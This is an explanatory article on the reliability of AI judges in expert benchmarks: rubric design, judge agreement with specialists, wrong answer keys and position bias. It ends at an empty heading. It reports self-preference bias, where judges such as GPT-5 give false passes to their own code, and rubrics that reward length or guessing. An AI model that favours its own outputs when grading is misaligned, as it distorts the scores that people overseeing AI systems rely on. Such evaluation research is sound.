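# How reliable is AI grading in expert-domain benchmarks?

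## What model-graded expert benchmarks are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI models. Many recent benchmarks in law, medicine and finance require written answers like those a professional would give a client or colleague. A second language model, the judge, then grades the tested model's answers against a standard that specialists have written. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade open-text legal answers, found that the leading legal benchmarks have moved to this design since 2025. The specialists do most of their work once, when they write the standard, and the judge can then apply it to any number of answers. The reliability of the scores depends largely on how closely the judge's grades match those the specialists would give.

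### Why specialist answers are hard to grade

A multiple-choice exam needs no judge, because a few lines of code can compare the chosen letter with the key, but it tests something narrower than professional work. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on both kinds of task, using Chinese-language material. On 319 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines, every model got at least 311 right, so those results alone would give a hospital almost no basis for choosing between them. On tasks that presented a patient's laboratory report and left the model to recognise the clinical problem, they earned between 18% and 45% of the available points. The two kinds of task differ in format, scoring and difficulty, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

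Open answers are harder to score because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Older automatic methods measured how closely an answer resembled a reference answer, which a specialist had written for the same task. One common method, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that the two texts share. Nagl reports that ROUGE scores for legal summaries had a correlation of only .13 to .21 with experts' scores, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In one set of case-law analyses, the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations. Legal answers are also hard to score because two answers can reach different results and both be defensible. German examiners may not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong just because the model solution reached a different result.

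Specialists can judge such answers, but their time is scarce. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering finance, consulting, physics and chemistry, needed 10 to 20 hours of a specialist's time for each of 80 tasks. That time covered the task, its grading standard and the marking of three answers. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, had three different experts work on each task and paid each of them roughly $44 to $74. Marking by hand is impractical at full scale. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for law and finance, tested 20 models three times each against 19,356 requirements, which comes to more than a million verdicts.

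Specialists also disagree with one another. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of .58, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, compared with .96 for the average of all 17 professors' grades. Anyone who tests an AI judge against expert grades therefore has to specify which expert or how many experts gave them.

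### From question to published figure

The following example, including the law, is invented to illustrate the steps. A tenant writes that she moved out six weeks ago and her landlord has kept her deposit. She asks what she can do. Under section 12 of the Tenancy Act, a landlord has 30 days to return a deposit. The only exception is that a landlord who sends an itemised list of damage within those 30 days may keep the cost of the repairs.

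The tenant's question is the task. The tested model answers:

> Under section 12 of the Tenancy Act, your landlord had 30 days from the end of the tenancy to return your deposit, and that time has passed. The next step is to write to him asking for payment within 14 days, and to keep a copy of the letter. If he does not pay, you can file a claim in the small claims court.

Before any model saw the question, housing lawyers wrote a rubric for it, which is a list of the requirements that a good answer must meet. Each requirement is a criterion. The judge receives the answer and one criterion at a time, in a prompt such as this:

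> Below are an answer to a tenant's question and one requirement. Decide whether the answer meets the requirement. Explain your decision in one sentence, then write MET or NOT MET.
>
> Answer: [the text above]
>
> Requirement: The answer explains that the landlord may keep the cost of repairs if he sent an itemised list of damage within the 30 days.

The judge outputs an explanation that the answer gives the deadline but no circumstance in which the landlord may keep money, followed by the verdict NOT MET. Four more calls produce the remaining verdicts.

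| Criterion | Requirement | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | States that the landlord had 30 days to return the deposit | Met |
| Exception | Explains that the landlord may keep repair costs if he sent an itemised list in time | Not met |
| Next step | Advises the tenant to demand the deposit in writing | Met |
| Correct citation | Cites section 12 of the Tenancy Act | Met |
| No false statement | Makes no false statement about the law | Met |

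The answer meets 4 of 5 criteria, a criterion pass rate of 80%, but it fails under an all-pass rule, which requires every criterion. The unmet criterion may matter more to the tenant than the other four together, because she will probably lose her claim for the full deposit if the landlord did send a list in time.

Judge prompts vary in length. The one Wang and colleagues settled on is barely longer than a line. It contains the answer and the criterion, and requires a bare yes or no. They leave out the original task because each criterion should make sense without it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software for the whole process, in which the judge must give a reason for every verdict and may reply that it cannot assess the criterion. The software sends each criterion in a separate call so that the judge's assessment of one quality does not affect its verdict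 on another. Some benchmarks use a reference answer instead of a rubric, or alongside one, and the judge compares the answer being graded with the reference.

A program turns the verdicts into a score. When criteria have different weights, the usual formula adds the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total of the positive weights. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so meeting one lowers the sum. The program keeps the result between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the tenant's answer scores 4/5, or 0.80. If the lawyers had given the exception a weight of 6 and each other criterion a weight of 1, the answer would score 4/10, or 0.40. The published figure is the average score over all tasks.

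The benchmarks already mentioned follow this path on a larger scale.

| Benchmark | Fields | Tasks | Criteria | Best score at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench (Wang and colleagues) | Finance, consulting, physics, chemistry | 80 | about 2,450 | 65.9% |
| PRBench (Akyürek and colleagues) | Law, finance | 1,100 | 19,356 | 50% in law, 51% in finance |
| Med Evidence Bench (Zhao and colleagues) | Medicine | 1,536 | 6,411 | 56.3% |

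These percentages can't be compared, even loosely, because the benchmarks score answers differently. PRBench deducts points for faults, with weights from −10 to +10, while Med Evidence Bench gives no points for a task if the answer contains a safety-critical error. All three benchmarks use model grading, which is now the usual method. Of the ten professional benchmarks that Akyürek and colleagues compare, including their own, seven use a language model for at least part of the grading.

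Model grading assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Wang and colleagues argue for this using Sudoku, where anyone who knows the rules can check a grid that took an expert a long time to fill. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) objects that the two abilities probably go together, so a model that is weak in a field may be a poor judge in it. A good rubric partly answers this objection by giving the judge some of the knowledge it needs. For example, a judge can apply the criterion "Cites section 12 of the Tenancy Act" just by reading the answer, but it needs to know housing law to apply "Makes no false statement about the law."

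A judge can make two kinds of error. A false pass occurs when the judge marks a criterion as met but specialists say it is not. This would have happened if the answer had cited section 21, on rent increases, and the judge had accepted the citation because it named the right statute and gave a section number. A false fail occurs when the judge marks a criterion as not met but specialists say it is. This would have happened if the answer had said that the landlord "can hang on to the repair money if he wrote to you in time, setting out the damage item by item", and the judge had found no exception because the phrase "itemised list" was missing. One error of each kind in the same answer leaves an unweighted total unchanged, so a plausible average is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

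AI judges can give high marks to work that experts fail. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports on an experiment in which three models wrote judgments for the qualifying exam for Poland's public-procurement appeals board, and the official committee marked them. The committee observed that non-experts could mistake the most advanced models' texts for professional drafting, but it failed all three judgments for fundamental errors, giving them between 8 and 37 points out of 100. An AI judge with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt gave them 85 to 90, according to Nagl. The sample is small and ageing, with only three texts by models from early 2025, but ordinary differences between graders are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

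### The MT-Bench result

The best-known figure for AI grading comes from general chat. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in categories from creative writing to mathematics. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers from six chat models and picked the better one. GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result is the source of the widely repeated claim that language models judge about as well as people do, with over 80% agreement.

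Both percentages leave out ties. With ties counted, agreement on the first part of each question falls to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people. Without ties, a grader choosing at random would agree half the time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48, where kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones.

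The study is sound for its own purpose, predicting what people like in a chat assistant, but it is poor evidence for a benchmark in law or medicine. Choosing the more appealing of two answers is a different task from deciding whether an answer states the exception to a deadline. A graduate student might well prefer the tenant's answer above, which is clear, polite and practical, to a clumsier one that mentions the itemised list, though a housing lawyer might not. Zheng and colleagues themselves found that GPT-4 made errors as a judge when answers could be plainly wrong. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and added its solution to the judge prompt as a reference, these errors fell to 3 in 20.

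Agreement between the judge and humans dropped when researchers tried the same pairwise method with specialists. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists and gave each group answers to 25 questions from its field. The judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%.

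AI judges have improved a great deal since 2024, but their results in medicine are still uneven. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the rubrics from published clinical studies and compared their scores with those of the physicians who had graded the same answers. On a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the physicians on 28% of answers, GPT-5 on 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 68%. The physicians agreed with each other on 67%. On emergency-department cases, Claude agreed with the physicians 91% of the time, compared with 88% among the physicians themselves. No off-the-shelf model matched the physicians on all five tasks in the comparison. An agreement figure therefore applies only to the judge, rubric and kind of task it was measured on, and benchmark builders can't assume it will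 hold for their own.

### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if grading the same answers again would give the same result, whether with the same judge on another day or with a different judge. It is valid if it measures what its publisher says it measures. If a company reports 80% on a set of tenancy questions as "accuracy in housing law", a second run that also gives 80% is evidence that the score is reliable, but not that it measures accuracy in housing law.

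Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with a consistency above 0.95 out of 1. But both also favoured answers based on their position in the prompt. The researchers showed every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate differed from this by 19 percentage points, and Gemini's by about 12. Running either judge again would reproduce the bias.

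Grades can also be unreliable, even with a detailed rubric. On the diagnostic cases that Buckley and colleagues used, the same answers averaged 74% with Gemini as judge, 59% with GPT-5 and 57% with Claude. The 59% score therefore reflects GPT-5's severity as well as the quality of the answers.

A score can lack validity even when the judge applies every criterion as a specialist would. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 clinical cases a few words at a time and graded its answers with a model they had trained to score as physicians do. On four of five questions about how to manage a patient, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points after seeing no more than the first 50 tokens of the case, about 40 words. The researchers suggest that the questions revealed key details and that the rubrics may reward good guesses over clinical reasoning. Zhao and colleagues prompted two models for concise,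 normal and detailed answers to the same tasks. Both models scored higher with longer answers, as expected, since each additional sentence is another chance to satisfy a criterion. A better judge would fix neither problem, because both come from the questions and rubrics that specialists wrote.

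## Writing criteria that a model can grade

A reference answer is quicker to write than a rubric because an expert can answer the question without thinking about grading. But unlike a rubric, it doesn't specify which parts matter, so the grading model has to infer this. If a lawyer's reference answer advises a tenant to send a letter by registered post, the model might mark down every answer that omits this, even though the lawyer meant it as a small extra.

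Some methods derive the criteria from an existing answer. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) describes a method in which a language model breaks the reference answer into self-contained scoring points of differing importance. The method in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) starts from the tested model's answer instead. A model splits that answer into single assertions, gives each a label such as "correct" or "irrelevant", and adds any important points that are missing. The reference answer is optional, but without one the judge has to rely on its own legal knowledge.

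A rubric can also be too general. Criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity would fit any question, so they would give the judge no information about deposits. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based grading, cites research on computer code in which rubrics written for each question far outperformed generic ones.

### One requirement per criterion

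Malaquias (2026), whose benchmark *Prosa* is built from chats in Brazilian Portuguese, argues that a single overall score makes the judge weigh many qualities at once, which makes the score harder to reproduce and hides the reasons for it. A yes/no verdict on one criterion answers a much narrower question.

This advantage shrinks when a criterion contains several requirements. For example, the exception in the tenant's rubric lets the landlord keep repair costs if he sent an itemised list and did so within 30 days. If an answer mentions the list but not the time limit, judges may reasonably disagree about whether it meets the criterion. Splitting the criterion in two solves this, but if all criteria count equally, it also doubles the weight of the exception, so an answer that never mentions it fails two criteria instead of one. The refinement procedure that Malaquias describes splits coarse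 criteria but also removes those that overlap or conflict.

The vaguest criterion in the tenant's rubric is "Makes no false statement about the law". The lawyers could replace it with the false statements that they most expect to see:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that the landlord may keep repair costs even if he sent the itemised list after the 30 days | −4 |
| States that the landlord may keep money for something other than repairs, such as unpaid rent | −4 |
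| States that the landlord must return the full deposit even if he sent an itemised list in time | −4 |
| Gives a deadline other than 30 days | −2 |

The judge can apply each of these just by reading the answer. An answer that gives a deadline of 60 days already fails the original deadline criterion, so the last penalty makes sense only if the lawyers think a wrong deadline does more harm than a missing one. The new list misses any error the lawyers did not foresee, such as an invented time limit for going to small claims court. To catch such errors, they could also keep the general criterion and add the relevant legislation to the judge prompt.

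### Weights and penalties

Changing the weights can halve a score, as it did in the tenant example, so they need as much review as the wording of the criteria. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes weighting each claim in an answer by the risk to the user. The error rate is the total weight of the claims that are unsupported, too broad or out of scope, divided by the total weight of all claims. An answer with three sound claims of weight 1 and an unsupported one of weight 5 has an error rate of 5/8, or 63%, compared with 25% if every claim counts equally. Some benchmarks also have critical criteria, and an answer that misses any one of them can fail the whole task.

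### Who writes and who reviews

Rubrics take specialists a lot of time to write. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that one rubric, for summaries of lawsuits, took more than 10 hours of expert effort, and that the language models of the time could not write rubrics as good.

A model can write better criteria when it starts from a specialist's answer. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, had a model draft criteria for 224 legal questions. Legal editors had written a reference answer to each question and separated required information from merely helpful material. Experts then reviewed all 979 criteria, changing 12%, discarding 0.7% and adding 2%. Some changes tightened loose wording, and others separated a requirement about a statute from one about case law. Experts also rewrote criteria that demanded one particular precedent when others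 would serve equally well. Under the original wording, the judge would have failed correct answers that cited a different precedent.

Going by these figures, having a model draft the criteria seems to take little work and be fairly safe, but the editors had already made the main legal decisions when they wrote the references. The low rate of additions is also weaker evidence than the low rate of changes, because reviewers can easily overlook a requirement that is missing from a list.

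### Turning answers into checklists

ExpertLongBench contains 1,050 samples of 11 kinds of professional work, such as case summaries and clinical notes. Samples of the same kind share a rubric of 5 to 41 items. The items are closer to headings than to yes/no requirements. For a case summary, they include the cause of action, its legal basis and the remedy the claimant wants.

In the grading method, called CLEAR, a language model copies out whatever belongs under each heading from the specialist's reference and from the tested model's answer, writing "N/A" if there is nothing. The judge then compares the two entries under each heading. Suppose the reference gives the remedy as "damages and an injunction" and the answer gives only "damages". Because the answer omits the injunction but adds nothing new, the item counts towards precision, the share of items on which the answer adds nothing that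 the reference lacks, but not towards recall, the share on which the answer covers everything in the reference. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low.

In 2025, the best of 11 models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.8%. That score is now dated, but another result still matters for rubric design. The models produced material for more than 67% of the required items, but much of it was wrong. A judge that checked only whether a summary named a remedy, not whether the remedy was correct, would have given far higher scores.

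Ruan and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against Gemini 2.0 Flash on four kinds of task and found high agreement (kappas of 0.81 to 0.89). This is evidence that the comparison step doesn't depend much on the choice of model, but it doesn't show that specialists would have reached the same verdicts.

CLEAR ignores anything in an answer that falls outside the rubric, so a false statement on another subject doesn't lower the score. Yu and colleagues, most of them at Thomson Reuters, avoid this with DeCE, which scores accuracy and coverage separately. For accuracy, a model breaks the answer into individual claims and the judge checks each one against the full reference. For coverage, the judge checks the answer against criteria drawn only from the required part of the reference. In their example, a question about expert affidavits in Minnesota malpractice cases, the reference supported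 four of the answer's six claims, for an accuracy of 0.67, and the answer met three of the four criteria, for a coverage of 0.75.

Scoring coverage and accuracy separately can reveal problems that a single mark misses. When a judge gave each answer one mark from 0 to 4, 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers received the top mark. Under DeCE, the same model had a median coverage of about 1 but a median accuracy of only about 0.42. Some of the claims that the reference didn't support may have been correct, because a legal question often has more valid citations than the reference contains. For this reason, Yu and colleagues gave coverage more weight when they combined the two scores.

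DeCE's combined score had a correlation of 0.78 with lawyers' scores, compared with 0.35 for the single mark. The lawyers scored answers in the same two parts as DeCE, which probably helped, but two other methods that also reported accuracy and coverage reached only 0.42 and 0.48. The comparison used 100 answers to 20 questions, and only one lawyer marked each answer, so it doesn't measure how much lawyers agree with one another. Thomson Reuters has kept the method, and *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the company's own language models, describes DeCE as its judge.

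### Rubric scores and preferences compared

Lawyers can also choose the better of two answers without grading against criteria. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private benchmark owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it. The rubrics included points for good features and deductions for faults such as invented facts.

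To compare the methods, the researchers needed answers whose relative quality they already knew, so they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate versions. These differed in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance, and a lawyer with more than 30 years of experience found the differences realistic. Each participating lawyer alternated between methods, scoring three answers with the rubric on one task and comparing three pairs on the next. As a group, the lawyers used both methods on the same 30 tasks, but no lawyer used both on a single task. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

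| | Rubric scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that matched the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooled by task | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Chance would give 50% in the first row, so the rubrics barely distinguished the three levels. Individual preferences often disagreed, but pooling about 17 of them for each pair of levels on each task recovered the intended order almost every time. Comparisons also worked better than rubrics for all eight language models tested as judges.

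This result is weaker evidence against rubrics than it looks, because the longer answer was the intended better one in 99.3% of comparisons. A lawyer who always preferred the longer answer would have scored almost perfectly. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answers' win rate on these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps one answer as much as it hurts the other, about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length, and excellent answers would win 57% of comparisons at equal length. That is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, though the two figures come from different sets of comparisons. Longer legal answers may, however, be better because they contain more analysis.

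The rubrics may also have measured whether memos covered the required points rather than how well they did so. About three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons between two versions were ties. If an excellent and an intermediate memo both contain the required points, a rubric that lists those points should give them similar scores. That is a weakness if the benchmark is meant to reward depth and nuance, but not if it is meant to check for essential content.

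Penalties caused a separate problem when GPT-5.4 was the judge. They cancelled out the extra points that better answers had earned, and removing the penalties brought the rubric ranking much closer to the intended one. Removing them made little difference to the lawyers' scores. Anyone who adds penalties to a rubric should therefore check separately how the judge applies them.

### What yes/no criteria can miss

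In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) of Thomson Reuters raises a different objection, that a score based only on yes/no criteria can hide serious failures. An answer may identify the right legal doctrine but misapply it, or cite a real case that does not support the claim it is cited for. The second error is especially hard to spot because the case exists and the claim may be correct.

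Thomson Reuters' benchmark, CoCoBench, combines automated grading with review by experienced attorneys, who assess correctness, completeness, readability and overall fitness for professional use. On 50 tasks that would take a lawyer six hours on average, attorneys preferred CoCounsel Legal's answer to the expert-written reference nearly 40% of the time. Thomson Reuters sells CoCounsel Legal, so it has a commercial interest in both the result and the argument that other benchmarks are inadequate. Alexander does not report how many attorneys took part, how often they agreed or whether they knew which answer came from the product.

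The objection is right about many existing criteria. An answer that wrongly cited section 12 of the Tenancy Act as the source of the small claims procedure would still meet the criterion "Cites section 12 of the Tenancy Act". Lawyers can fix this and keep yes/no verdicts by writing "Cites section 12 as the source of the 30-day deadline" instead. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* sets out a general version, in which one score records whether each authority exists and another records whether it supports the claim, applies in the right jurisdiction and at the right time, and is still good law. Criteria can also test whether an answer applies the law to the facts rather than only reciting the rule, as in "States that the deadline has passed, because the tenant moved out six weeks ago".

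Yes/no criteria are also easier to check and reuse. A lawyer who disputes a verdict can compare the criterion with the relevant sentence, and a builder can apply the same criteria to next year's models. An attorney's overall impression can't be checked or reused in this way, and attorneys' impressions differ. In JudgmentBench, a lawyer's preference between two quality levels matched the majority of the other lawyers only 66% of the time. Yang and colleagues themselves see a continuing role for rubrics where people need to know what a score measures. Attorney review is most useful for judging qualities that nobody can specify in advance and for finding criteria missing from the rubric.

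### When the key is wrong

If attorneys prefer the product's answer to the reference on nearly 40% of tasks, the reference is not a safe upper limit on quality. It can also be wrong. If the housing lawyers had used an old version of the Act and written 14 days into the deadline criterion, the judge would fail every answer with the correct figure and pass an answer that repeated the outdated one. A more accurate judge would not help. Other criteria are impossible to meet, like those removed from the Legal Agent Benchmark.

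Leading specialists make such mistakes too. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. They used numerical answers that a program could check, because a model judge might have introduced errors of its own. Several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers were at first marked wrong because the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors. After the experts rechecked and corrected their solutions, Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

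People find errors of this kind only when they investigate a disagreement. If a model makes the same mistake as the expert, its answer matches the key and nobody has a reason to check it.

The best-known dispute concerns *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions collected from specialists in many fields. FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked the chemistry and biology questions and found that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to the published literature. *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* (The Decoder) reports that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. Scale AI, which helped to create the exam, later did its own check and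 put the error rate at 18%.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then reviewed the entire exam, confirming 668 questions as they stood, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Wrong molecular masses had made one chemistry question impossible to solve. Models scored about 7 to 10 points higher on the cleaned exam as a whole, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose text or answer had changed.

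Errors in the answer key usually hurt strong models most. Suppose a share *e* of the questions have a wrong key. A model that would get a share *p* of all questions right, and never matches a wrong key, scores (1 − *e*) × *p*. Even a perfect model cannot score above 1 − *e*, and the loss, *e* × *p*, grows with the model's ability. With 10% of keys wrong, a model with a true score of 95% gets 85.5%, a loss of 9.5 points, while one with a true score of 50% gets 45%, a loss of 5. The gap between them shrinks from 45 points to 40.5. A weaker model may even gain if it tends to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

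Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found this pattern in the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists examined 98 questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They attributed 86 of the failures to faulty questions or keys, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model. Without the 86 faulty questions, the scores changed as follows:

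| Model | All 202 questions | Remaining 116 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.3% | 78.7% | 31.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 75.7% | 28.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.0% | 72.8% | 25.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.0% | 64.9% | 23.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 31.8% | 51.1% | 19.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.3% | 38.8% | 14.5 |

The physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, which exaggerates the effect for that model. But the other five models show the same trend, and every score rose by a similar factor (1.5 to 1.7), as the formula predicts.

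The pattern is not universal. In the comparison by Zhai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on the original exam but gained only 7.8 points on the cleaned version, while the weaker DeepSeek V3.2 gained 11.5. The formula treats every model's score on faulty questions as zero, but Gemini had already scored 19% on them, compared with DeepSeek's 8%, so it had less to gain. Gemini may have scored higher on these questions because some were badly worded but had a correct answer, which a strong model could still work out.

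Builders can look for wrong keys before publication by having several strong models attempt each task. They can then send the specialists every case where the models agree with one another but not with the key. Zhai and colleagues similarly used repeated attempts by several models as evidence for human reviewers. The specialists should also recheck a random sample of the answers that passed, because a review limited to failures can only raise scores.

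## Choosing and instructing the judge

Once the rubric is written, the builder has to choose a judge, write its prompt and decide what it can read. Each choice can change the verdicts on the same answers.

### Which model

The most direct evidence on judges that apply one criterion at a time comes from RuVerBench (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*). It has 2,458 items, each pairing a criterion with a piece of AI work. The work is a research report in 1,615 items and the transcript of a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs programs by itself) in the other 843. The reports average about 7,100 tokens and the transcripts 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled every item. They agreed on 90%, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

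The researchers then measured the balanced accuracy of 18 judges. This is the average of the share of met criteria that a judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as not met. Guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
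| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human labellers (average) | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges did about as well as the human labellers, even though the final labels came largely from those same people. The ranking of the judges depends on the material, and a small model such as Qwen3.5-9B is nearly good enough for reports but not for transcripts. A judge with a 5% error rate still gets about one verdict wrong per answer on a rubric of 20 criteria. Real rubrics are also likely to be harder, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or combined several conditions, and their labellers were not lawyers or doctors. However, these judges date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

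Judges with similar scores can have different biases. On coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 tended to apply requirements that were not in the criterion, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were lenient and Claude was strict.

Weak judges can agree barely more than chance would predict. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), three small models graded chatbots' answers to simulated mental-health patients. The judges marked whether each answer advised managing symptoms at home, seeking medical care, or getting a test or seeing a specialist. Their mean kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.118. The Llama judge marked nearly every answer as recommending both home management and medical care, so it agreed with the OLMo judge on home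 management only 31% of the time. On tests and specialists, every pair of judges agreed at least 96% of the time, but mainly because almost all verdicts were "no", and Llama's kappa with each of the others was zero.

Changing the judge could reverse a finding. OLMo's verdicts implied that one chatbot recommended medical care more often to patients who gave few details than to those who gave many. Qwen's verdicts on the same chatbot implied the opposite, and both differences were statistically significant. A significance test assumes the verdicts are correct, so it can't detect a biased judge. Without labels from clinicians, nobody can tell which judge was right. The three models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the 0.118 figure is a poor guide to current leading models. But Liu and colleagues' advice to use several judges and publish their agreement applies to any benchmark without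 specialist labels.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may give higher marks to its own answers or to those of related models. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this bias from real differences in quality by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers out of 10. Answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

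Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, with the pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted how often the model picked its own answer both times. The baseline was how often the same model picked a given answer both times when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, a bias of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, at 19% against 42%. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no clear bias.

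A model's bias had no clear relation to the quality of its own answers. Of the thirteen models that picked the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8 points, and three stayed within that range. Some of the measured bias may be real differences in quality that GPT-5 and Gemini missed, since their scores correlated with each other at only 0.66.

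Yes/no criteria reduce judges' bias toward their own output compared with head-to-head comparisons, but they don't remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on tasks where a program can establish the right verdict. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to give a false pass to its own code as to code by unrelated models. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so the ratio compares small numbers, but it remained between 7 and 15 for outputs of similar difficulty. On simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of the 12 judges showed a clear bias.

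The effect on a published score is easier to see in HealthBench, a medical chat benchmark with 48,562 criteria. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five judges from different families, after adjusting for how strict the judge was overall. By this measure, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, Gemma 3 4B by 10.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5, while Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no bias. The five-judge vote is not a physician's opinion, so some of GPT-5's extra points may have been deserved. Even so, a 3-point lead for GPT-5 would be weak evidence that it is the better model if GPT-5 was also the judge. The bias was stronger for criteria that describe faults, and for those on communication and emergency referrals.

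Removing model names from the answers isn't enough to keep a judge from favoring related models, because this bias appeared in the instruction-following test even though the prompts contained no model names. A judge from a model family outside the comparison avoids the most direct conflict of interest. If the benchmark tests every major family, the builder can instead report scores from two or more judges.

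### One criterion per call

Grading each criterion in a separate call costs more because every call repeats the material. With 20 criteria and a 49,400-token transcript, the judge reads almost a million tokens, compared with about 50,000 in a single call. Peng and colleagues tested six judges on several criteria at once. On research reports, the change in balanced accuracy ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding transcripts, all six judges did worse with four or five criteria in a call, and most lost between 15 and 35 points.

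These tests used a fifth of the dataset, and that fifth probably contained only about 30 unmet coding criteria, so the individual figures are rough. But losses this large in every judge are unlikely to be chance. For an answer as short as the one to the tenant, a builder could reasonably try grouping criteria in one call and check whether the verdicts change. Separate calls are worth the money for a long file or an agent's transcript, although Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference with one criterion per call than with the whole rubric.

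### Yes/no or a scale

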